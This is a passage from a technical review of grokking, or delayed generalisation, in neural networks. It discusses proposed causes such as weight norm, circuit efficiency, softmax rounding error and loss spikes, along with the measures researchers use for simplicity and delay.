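The first term is the shrinking time again, multiplied by a factor $s$ that reflects how Adam rescales the gradient. The other terms are corrections that do not depend on the learning rate. The last one quadruples when weight decay is halved, so the delay need not be exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. This may be one reason experiments have found different exponents.

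Luo and colleagues trained small networks on $S_5$ and on addition modulo 127, with ten runs at each setting, and curves of the predicted shape fit the measured times well. The constants depend on the task, so this result supports the form of the law more than its ability to predict the delay on a new task. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, large batches and noise that is equally strong in all directions late in training. It also assumes that generalising solutions have smaller norms than memorising ones, so it does not cover runs in which the norm rises.

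### Delay in linear models

A more sceptical view is that a model generalises late because its training and test errors fall at different speeds, and that nothing special happens when it does. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows this for linear regression with $d$ random inputs and $N$ examples, without noise or weight decay.

The training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If $\nu_i$ is the variance of the training inputs in direction $i$, gradient flow shrinks the squared error in that direction in proportion to $e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}$. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the two losses are approximately

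$$L_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \nu_i e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}$$

Directions with little variance in the training set hardly affect the training loss, and the model learns them slowly. For two directions with variances 1 and 0.01, the training loss is about 0.0045 when $4\eta t = 10$, but the test loss is still 0.45. The test loss takes 47 times as long to reach 0.0045, at $4\eta t \approx 470$.

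Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold. Accuracy then rises quickly when the loss nears that threshold, even though the loss itself is falling smoothly. With $r = d/N$ below 1, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{r}}}{2\eta(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 41 steps for $r = 0.1$, 720 for $r = 0.5$ and 56,000 for $r = 0.9$. The delay goes to infinity as $r$ approaches 1. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the training data leave some directions undetermined, and the model never generalises perfectly.

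In classification, the delay can arise without an arbitrary threshold. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, study two classes that differ in one input, while $d$ other inputs contain only noise. If $d$ is more than half the number of examples, and both are large, the noise alone almost certainly separates the training classes. By the maximum-margin theorem, the classifier then always relies partly on the noise. If $d$ is less than half the number of examples, the weights on the noise eventually stop growing, while the weight on the useful input keeps growing like $\log t$, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

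Just below the halfway point, the noise weights grow very large before they stop growing. If the noise is also strong, they reach that size quickly, and the useful weight takes a long time to catch up because it grows only logarithmically. The test loss rises and then falls, even without weight decay. Beck and colleagues conjecture that delayed generalisation generally occurs near such a critical point. This is consistent with Power and colleagues' finding that the delay appears when the training set is close to the smallest size that allows generalisation.

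A linear classifier can also generalise late when its classes are clearly separable. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) assumes that the best boundary passes through the origin. The learned boundary's distance from the origin is $|b|/\|w\|$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is a constant added to the score. If one class has more examples at the edge of the margin, $b$ moves away from zero and settles at a fixed value, about 0.14 when that class has a third more of them. The boundary then returns to the origin only as fast as $\|w\|$ grows, and that growth is logarithmic.

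In one experiment, test accuracy on ordinary examples reached 100% within about 100 epochs. On examples concentrated near the boundary, accuracy rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the usual form of grokking, since a model that had memorised its training data would also do badly on ordinary test examples.

These linear models show that a late rise in test accuracy is not enough evidence that a model has started to compute its answers in a new way. But the regression model of Levi and colleagues does not describe the original experiments well, because its test loss falls throughout, whereas the test loss in Power and colleagues' division run rose for a long time before it fell. Linear models also can't represent the changes that researchers found inside networks trained on modular addition, where a circuit for the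 rule forms during the plateau.

### Which experiments would separate the models

The models conflict most clearly over the weight norm. In the norm-separation law and the shell model, the norm has to fall before the network generalises, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' account it can rise, as it did in their runs without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that researchers have often found a correlation between the norm and delayed generalisation, but that the causal relationship is still unclear.

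An experiment could separate these accounts by rescaling the weights to the same norm after every step once the network has memorised the training set, and repeating this with several output multipliers $m$. The norm-separation law predicts no delay in these runs, because the norm is the same at memorisation and after generalisation. If feature learning sets the delay, networks should still generalise late, and later for larger $m$. Each multiplier would have to allow logits large enough to fit the training set; otherwise, a failure to generalise would not be evidence against either account.

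A second experiment could test whether the two errors merely fall at different speeds. It would freeze the hidden layers when the network has just memorised its training set and continue to train only the output layer. If the features are already good enough and the output layer is slow to use them, test accuracy should still rise late. If the network has yet to learn the features, test accuracy should stay low. An intermediate result is also possible, because Swaroop found that networks which have only just memorised can already contain parts of a working algorithm. It would therefore help to freeze the layers at several points along the plateau.

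## Interventions that test proposed causes of the delay

Many properties of a network change at about the time it generalises, including its weight norm, the size of its logits and the rank of its weight matrices. To find out which of these changes cause generalisation, researchers have to alter one property and see whether the delay changes.

### Weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) propose that networks generalise best when their weight norm is in a moderate range. They trained networks at many fixed norms by rescaling the weights after every step. With small training sets, the training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss was lowest at a moderate norm and rose on either side. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has reduced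 its norm.

If large initial weights cause the delay, they should also produce one on tasks that normally have none. They did so with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only when the training sets were small. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. With 200 molecules and initial weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. The molecule networks were trained without weight decay, so something else must have moved them towards a better solution.

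Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also removed the delay in a task where it normally occurs. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 while holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual initial value, and training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Some observations suggest that a network must reach a particular norm before it can generalise. Manir and Rupa found that in five networks of the same width, the typical size of a weight when they generalised was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of only 15%. But Kumar and colleagues found that other networks generalise while their norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a similar result for handwritten digits. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the norm of a network without weight decay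 rose while the network generalised and continued to rise when test accuracy later collapsed.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the threshold directly. They first recorded the norm at which freely trained networks generalised on modular addition. For a given modulus and weight decay, it varied by only 1% to 2% as the training share went from 30% to 65% of the table. They then trained new networks with the norm held at a multiple $\rho$ of this value throughout. The networks generalised at every multiple from 0.85 to 1.15, and the time they took was proportional to

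$$e^{7.5\rho}$$

By this formula, fixing the norm 10% above its natural value roughly doubles the time, and raising the fixed norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times the natural value makes the time about 9.5 times as long. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

These results rule out the idea that a network must reach one particular norm to generalise. They also conflict with the simplest reading of the same group's norm-separation law, under which there should be no delay if the norm never changes. The norm still strongly affects how fast these networks generalise.

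One possible reason is that a step of a given size changes the direction of large weights less than that of small ones. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* argues that the step size relative to the norm matters more than the norm itself, and reports that raising this ratio can make a network generalise at a chosen time. Relative step size probably doesn't fully explain the fixed-norm experiment, because the largest norm there was only 1.35 times the smallest. Larger weights also produce larger logits in networks without normalisation, and the effect of the norm changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation.

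### Efficient circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares the weights that memorise with those that generalise, which a network's total norm does not distinguish. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits and weight decay penalises larger weights, so training can continue to strengthen the more efficient circuit and weaken the other after the network has fitted every training example.

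They propose that three ingredients are enough to produce delayed generalisation:

1. One circuit generalises, and another fits the training data without generalising.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

A simulation with two lookup tables tested this explanation. The generalising table was right on every input, while the other was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Gradient descent could change only how much each table contributed. The test loss fell late when the generalising table was more efficient but learned more slowly. It never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed. Because these conditions were built into the simulation, a separate test is needed to show whether they cause the delay in real networks.

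The theory predicts that enlarging the training set makes a memorising circuit less efficient, because it has to store more, but does not affect the efficiency of a generalising circuit, which already gives the right answer to new examples. If, for illustration, the generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 1,000 and the memorising circuit needs 1 per example, memorising is more efficient below 1,000 examples and generalising is more efficient above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

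Transformers trained on random labels, which they can fit only by memorising, needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the training set was larger. In networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm for modular addition, the weight norm needed to produce given logits did not depend on the amount of data.

The researchers also used their theory to predict an effect they call "ungrokking". They trained a transformer on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training it on a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transition was sharp and came at almost the same size for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. The second stage included no new examples, so the fall in test accuracy was not simply caused by new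 data overwriting old knowledge.

Near the critical size, the two circuits might instead both contribute substantially to the output. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs, each trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs. At least six runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, and the example they show reached 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have done so with more training.

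The two experiments give different critical sizes. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already generalised settled near 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

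Ungrokking is good evidence that the amount of data determines which kind of solution training with weight decay favours, since these networks started with a working generalising circuit and lost it. It is less direct evidence that efficiency is the reason, because the experiment changed the data and not the circuits' efficiency. The theory also does not explain why networks learn the generalising circuit more slowly, which is what causes the delay.

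### Rounding errors in the softmax

With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, many networks memorise a small training set and never generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this failure to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Standard 32-bit numbers have 24 binary digits of precision. If a computer adds a number smaller than about $2^{-23}$, or 0.00000012, to 1, the result is still 1. This affects the softmax once the correct logit is far above the others. Suppose three answers have logits 20, 0 and 0, and the first is correct. After dividing through by $e^{20}$, its probability is

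$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-20}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0000000041}$$

The computer rounds the denominator to 1, so the probability is exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient for the correct logit should be $-0.0000000041$ but also becomes 0. This matters because Adam rescales gradients and can turn even very small ones into useful steps. Prieto and colleagues call this rounding error softmax collapse.

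"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" attributes stalled generalisation to softmax collapse, in which rounding error makes the correct answer's gradient exactly zero. The experiments trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit, and earlier with 16-bit. Artificially setting the correct answer's gradient to zero also stopped generalisation.

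Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces $e^z$ in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(z) = \begin{cases} z + 1 & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - z} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

In the example above, the three values become 21, 1 and 1. The correct answer's probability is then $21/23 \approx 0.91$, so the network still has a clear error to reduce. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks generalised late on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, while their norms rose substantially.

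StableMax changes more than precision because it also gives confident answers a larger loss. On the smallest training set, 64-bit arithmetic alone did not lead to generalisation. Rounding error can stop a network's progress, but removing the error does not guarantee progress in the time available.

The second remedy addresses the growth of the logits. A homogeneous network that fits its training data can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its weights, and with them its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the gradient mostly pointed in this direction, so they built an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes that part:

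$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla L}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weights. For weights $(3, 4)$ and gradient $(-6, -7)$, that part is $(-5.52, -7.36)$, which leaves $(-0.48, 0.36)$, about 7% of the original length. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with the SGD version of this optimiser reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long memorising phase or weight decay.

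This is strong evidence that scaling up the logits contributes to the delay, but it does not separate the effect of logit growth from that of norm growth. The optimiser takes small steps at right angles to the weights, which hardly change their norm, so it does nearly the same thing as the fixed-norm training in *Omnigrok*.

### Late loss spikes

Some networks generalise with cross-entropy and no weight decay, and their training loss often jumps during training. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating cycle in networks trained with Adam. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly while the features barely change. The training loss then spikes, the features change quickly and the norm levels off. Test accuracy often jumps at the same time. In the paper's transformers without weight decay, delayed generalisation occurred almost only when such a "slingshot"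 began.

To test whether the spikes were necessary for generalisation, Thilak and colleagues raised $\epsilon$, a small constant that Adam adds when it divides by the recent size of the gradient. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the spikes disappeared and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. But raising $\epsilon$ also reduces how much Adam can amplify a tiny gradient. The maximum amplification is the learning rate divided by $\epsilon$, which fell from 100,000 to 100 when $\epsilon$ rose from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$. The network may therefore have failed to generalise because its late training was too slow.

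Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to softmax collapse. In exact arithmetic, the logits' gradients add up to zero. During collapse, the correct logit's gradient is zero while the others remain slightly positive. This imbalance makes the average weights of the last layer and the average features grow exponentially in opposite directions. Eventually the correct logit's lead shrinks on some example, and its gradient suddenly reappears. Adam has adapted to almost no gradient, so its next step is about 50 times as large as the last, and the loss returns to the level of guessing.

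Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, as did forcing the gradients to add up to zero. On modular division, however, each spike coincided with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Rounding errors can therefore accompany real improvement, perhaps because they move the weights away from a memorising solution.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, correct the error without changing the loss function. If $s$ is the sum of $e^{z_j - z_t}$ over the wrong answers $j$, where $t$ is the correct one, the gradient for the correct logit can be written in two ways:

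$$\frac{1}{1+s} - 1 = -\frac{s}{1+s}$$

The left side rounds to zero when $s$ is tiny, while the right side keeps its value. They trained transformers on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and compared test accuracy:

| Number format | Lead at which the gradient vanishes | Standard loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bf16) | 5.5 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
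| 64-bit | 36.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the corrected loss removed the spikes and the networks generalised sooner in all five runs. StableMax reached 97.3%. Without weight decay, a spike on the task $a^2 + b^2 \bmod 97$ cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while a network with the corrected loss reached 85%.

Spikes are therefore not necessary for delayed generalisation, and they can hinder it. Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes appear to help in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay because each spike enlarges the weights, which acts like lowering the learning rate.

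### Whether weight decay is necessary

Weight decay is the most reliable way to make a network generalise late instead of never, but it is not necessary. Power and colleagues' division network generalised without it, as did the networks with StableMax or ⊥Grad. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives such a delay mathematically for a model with one useful feature. The remaining influence of irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low even when the model's weight on that feature is nearly right.

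How much weight decay matters depends on the loss. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot their targets, so a network can't keep lowering the loss by scaling them up. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) reports that a network with one hidden layer and squared error generalised after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks trained with squared error did not generalise without weight decay, so squared error alone is not always enough.

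Cross-entropy has no such limit on the logits. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about $10^{100}$ steps to generalise. Runs that generalise far sooner must benefit from something else, such as Adam's rescaling of small gradients.

Even where weight decay helps, its effect depends on the amount. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that generalised was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.

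Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete because networks can generalise without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias also favours the efficient circuit, and that weight decay adds to this bias. This would explain why less weight decay usually means a longer delay, but they did not test the suggestion.

### Imposing low rank

If networks generalise because they become simpler, making them simpler in advance should shorten the delay. Rank is a natural measure of simplicity to try. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss drops as low-rank weights appear, but this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

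Mehendale and Chopra measured when effective rank fell in 29 one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97. Effective rank equals $k$ for a matrix with $k$ equally strong directions and is lower if a few directions dominate. Every transformer memorised its training set within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the weights leading into the hidden layer fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it generalised early or late. The fall began when test accuracy averaged 34%, so it can't have started the rise in accuracy, though it might have contributed to the later part.

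They then limited the rank from the start by writing a weight matrix as a product $AB$, where $A$ has only $r$ columns. Training behaves differently when a matrix is a product, even if $r$ is large enough to impose no limit, so they used an unrestricted product ($r = 128$) as the control. They trained five networks at each setting:

| Rank limit $r$ | Hidden-layer weights: generalised | Average steps | Embedding: generalised | Average steps |
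|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The averages include only networks that generalised, so the low averages for some restricted networks do not show that the limit helped. Networks trained without a limit ended up needing about 13 directions in the hidden-layer weights and 8 in the embedding. Most of the limits therefore left enough room for the final solution but made it harder to find. The embedding results are uneven, with more successes at rank 24 than at rank 32, so five runs per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect.

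The control changed the conclusion in a second type of network, with one hidden layer. Writing the network's first weight matrix as a product with no rank limit, which is the proper control, cut the time to generalise from 12,483 steps to 1,667. With a rank limit of 64, the time was 2,450 steps. The limit seems to make generalisation five times faster than in the original network, but it delays it relative to the control.

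Low rank is not necessary either. In the same type of network, trained with squared error, Mehendale and Chopra counted how many of the 128 directions they had to keep for the outputs to change by no more than 10%. They had to keep 122 before the network generalised and 127 at the end of training. In the transformers, the number fell from between 27 and 53 per matrix to about a dozen as test accuracy rose, at the same time as the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues identified.

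*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) similarly reports that networks still generalised when researchers suppressed neural collapse, in which a network's features for all examples of a class converge to one point.

These experiments count against the claim that networks generalise because their weight matrices lose rank, but they do not refute every claim that simplicity matters. Finding a rule may require a higher rank than the rule itself uses, and the rank may then fall because the extra directions are unused. Training could also favour the rule because it is simple by another measure, such as the norm needed to produce a given logit, which fixing the rank in advance does not test.

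### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, sped up generalisation without first settling which property of the network causes the delay. They treat the gradient for each weight as a signal that varies over time, and propose that its fast variations lead to memorising and its slow ones to generalising. Their method adds an amplified running average $h_t$ to the current gradient $g_t$. One version is

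$$h_t = \alpha h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t, \qquad \hat{g}_t = g_t + \kappa h_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far back the average reaches and $\kappa$ how strongly it counts. With $\alpha = 0.98$ and $\kappa = 5$, a gradient that stays at 1 eventually becomes 6, while one that alternates between 1 and $-1$ grows only to about 1.05. Lee and colleagues report that networks generalised more than 50 times faster, and that the method also worked on images, language and graphs.

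The speed-up fits the evidence from sparse parity that a weak but consistent gradient builds up the solution throughout the plateau. It does not show that slow gradients lead only to generalising solutions, because a consistent push towards larger logits would also be slow, and the method would amplify it too.

*NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a second network to transform the gradients. After each trial update, training adjusts this network to lower the loss on examples the update did not use. It therefore learns to favour updates that generalise, without anyone specifying in advance which part of the gradient produces them.

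## Measuring simplicity, progress and delay

Two studies of the same network can reach different conclusions about whether it became simpler or generalised late because they measured different things. Every common measure of simplicity is misleading in some cases, and the measured delay depends on choices such as the accuracy threshold and the number of training steps.

### Weight norm and sharpness

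Weight norm and sharpness (often measured by the largest curvature of the loss at a minimum) can both change while the network's function stays the same.

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden ReLU unit. The unit has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, so the output is $v \max(0,\, u \cdot x)$. Doubling $u$ doubles what the unit passes on, and halving $v$ cancels this exactly, so the output is the same for every input. Now suppose that the only training example is $x = (1, 3)$ with target 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature is $v^2\|x\|^2 + (u \cdot x)^2$. Three versions of the network compare as follows:

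| Network | $u$ | $v$ | Output for $(1, 3)$ | Weight norm | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 11 |
| B: first layer doubled, second halved | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.06 | 6.5 |
| C: first layer halved, second doubled | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.06 | 40.25 |

A, B and C all compute the same function, but A is the simplest by norm and B is the simplest by curvature. Although B and C have equal norms, C is six times as sharp as B.

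Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that rescaling the weights can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, it can increase many of the curvatures at once. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly the same also fails, because that volume is infinite for every minimum they consider. They found no such counterexample for sharpness measured only along a random subset of directions.

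Norms and curvatures can still be useful, because training favours some rescaled copies over others. Weight decay favours the copy with the smallest norm, which is A here, so norms are easier to compare between networks trained for a long time with weight decay. For other ReLU networks, researchers can rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms before comparing them. But flatness is still not necessary for generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

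### Measures based on the network's outputs

Rescaling cannot affect a measure that uses only the network's outputs, but the measure depends on how researchers arrange or sample the inputs. To compute Lempel-Ziv complexity, for example, researchers list the outputs in order and count how often a new pattern appears. With three input bits in counting order (000, 001 and so on up to 111), the function that copies the first bit gives 00001111 and parity gives 01101001. If the inputs with even parity came first, parity would give 00001111 instead. Researchers can therefore use this measure to compare functions only if they fix the order in advance, and the results apply to that order.

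Frequency content measures how much of a function consists of slow or fast waves. This depends on how the inputs are represented, which is a problem when they have no natural order, as in modular addition. Preprocessing affects the measurement even for images. Dinh and colleagues point out that transforming the inputs can greatly change how fast the output appears to vary.

In modular addition, researchers more often ask how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* gives these figures for one transformer at three points in training. The same six frequencies were the strongest throughout, and adding up their shares of the embedding's power gives:

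| Stage | Test accuracy | Share of power in the six frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Before generalising | 13% | 28% |
| At its best | 100% | 89% |
| After a later decline | 60% | 12% |

Concentration was highest when the network generalised best. After the decline, however, concentration was lower than it had been before the network generalised, even though test accuracy was much higher. Concentration alone therefore does not rank networks by how well they generalise.

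A third approach counts the linear regions of a ReLU network, which are the linear pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. Researchers count the pieces along a line between two inputs, or the unit boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that both counts drop when networks generalise. But a slight bend adds as much to these counts as a sharp one. Adding $0.000001 \max(0, x - 1)$ to the function $f(x) = x$ doubles the number of pieces but barely changes the function. The result also depends on where researchers count. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk reported in 2024 that during training the regions move away from the training examples and towards the boundaries between classes, so the count can fall in one place while it rises in another.

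### Effective rank and compressed size

Researchers calculate effective rank in more than one way. One version divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $\bar\sigma_i$ and computes

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i\right)$$

Another version, like the one Chang and Khanna applied to features, counts the directions needed to capture 90% of the variation. The two versions can differ widely. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety of 0.1, the formula gives about 17, but the 90% count is 1 because one direction captures 99% of the squared size.

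Multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not change effective rank, but rescaling single units does. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the effective rank is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the effective rank falls to 1.36.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measures a network's simplicity by the size of a compressed file of its weights. Raw weights compress badly because they contain random digits left over from initialisation and training. The method therefore approximates each matrix by one of lower rank if that saves space, rounds the weights, and compresses the result with the standard program bzip2. It tries many combinations of rank and rounding, and keeps the smallest file for which the loss changes by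 less than a tolerance $\epsilon$.

In regularised transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the compressed size of the network rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. In unregularised transformers trained on the same tasks, the compressed size stayed high and the networks did not generalise.

The result depends on the compression method. Applying bzip2 directly to the weights gave an almost flat curve. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large as those from the full method, and it did not show the fall in compressed size for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. Every compressed size is only an upper limit on the network's complexity, since a better method might produce a shorter description.

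The sizes also depend on the tolerance. The main results use $\epsilon = 1$, which is generous. If the loss is an average using natural logarithms, a rise of 1 can lower the typical probability of the right answer from nearly 1 to 0.37. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, so the pattern does not depend on this choice.

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of delayed generalisation. Their experiments do not establish this, because regularisation could have caused both the smaller files and the generalisation. A better test would measure the complexity of networks that generalise late without regularisation, such as those Prieto and colleagues trained with StableMax. DeMoss and colleagues also penalised effective rank directly, which produced the most compressible networks, but they added noise and weight decay at the same time.

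The compressed sizes are also too large to guarantee generalisation. The theorem they use limits the gap between training and test error to about $\sqrt{K/2n}$, where $K$ is the description length and $n$ the number of training examples. With the 2,554 examples for addition, a network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte for the theorem to guarantee anything, and none of their networks did.

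### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings can give the same function. Its measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, describes how fast the volume of good weights near a solution shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

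$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

With one weight and loss $w^2$, the good weights form an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A solution with a smaller coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next multiplies the volume by a constant, so it does not change $\lambda$.

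The coefficient of a real network is hard to compute, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They take a noisy random walk near the trained weights $w^*$ and record how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss on the walk} - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n\beta$ controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. With $n\beta = 30$ and an average rise of 0.2, the estimate is 6.

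The estimate depends on the settings of the walk. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports that some estimates failed because the walk became unstable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used the same settings for every solution and got some negative estimates, although a true coefficient cannot be negative. The walk had moved from the solution under study to another with lower loss. Smaller steps make this less of a problem, but the walk then needs more steps. For a later table, the researchers chose step sizes by hand.

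*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to vary the step size and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes. The step size ranged from 0.003 to 0.00001 across five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025). Changes within one of those experiments may be informative, but differences between them could partly come from the settings. The theory is also best understood for Bayesian learning, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes, and SGD may arrive at solutions differently.

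### Thresholds, losses and time axes

Researchers also define the delay differently. Bertolotti and Cazzola define it by a late fall in the test loss, while many experiments use test accuracy, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose a network answers 90% of test pairs modulo 113 correctly with near certainty, but on the other 10% gives the right answer a probability of only $e^{-50}$. This network has largely generalised if judged by accuracy, but its average loss is 5.0, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly, so judged by loss it has not started to generalise.

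Whether a network counts as having generalised also depends on the test accuracy required, which was 80%, 95% or 99% in the experiments described earlier. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* includes a run on handwritten digits whose test accuracy averaged 88.8% during its best phase, so the network generalised by the 80% threshold but apparently never reached 95%.

A threshold can also make smooth progress look sudden. A network's answer is correct when the right logit is higher than every other. Suppose that the right logit's average lead over the highest of the others rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and that the leads on different test examples have a standard deviation of 0.1. Accuracy then goes from 2% to 98% over the middle 2,000 steps, although the average lead grows at the same rate throughout.

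Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that similar effects explain many apparently sudden abilities of larger language models. Suppose an answer has ten digits, only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time then scores about 11%, and one that gets each digit right 99% of the time scores about 90%. Counting correct digits instead would show gradual improvement.

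This can't fully explain delayed generalisation. In the kernel machines of Mallinar and colleagues, the test loss was also flat at first, and in many networks it rises before it falls. Smooth measures such as restricted loss still help show whether a jump in accuracy came from a sudden change inside the network.

Logarithmic time axes also make the rise look faster. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the plateau lasted from about step 1,000 to step 100,000, and the rise continued from there to about step 1,000,000. The plateau therefore looks twice as long as the rise on a logarithmic axis, even though the rise took about nine times as many steps.

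### Few runs and short runs

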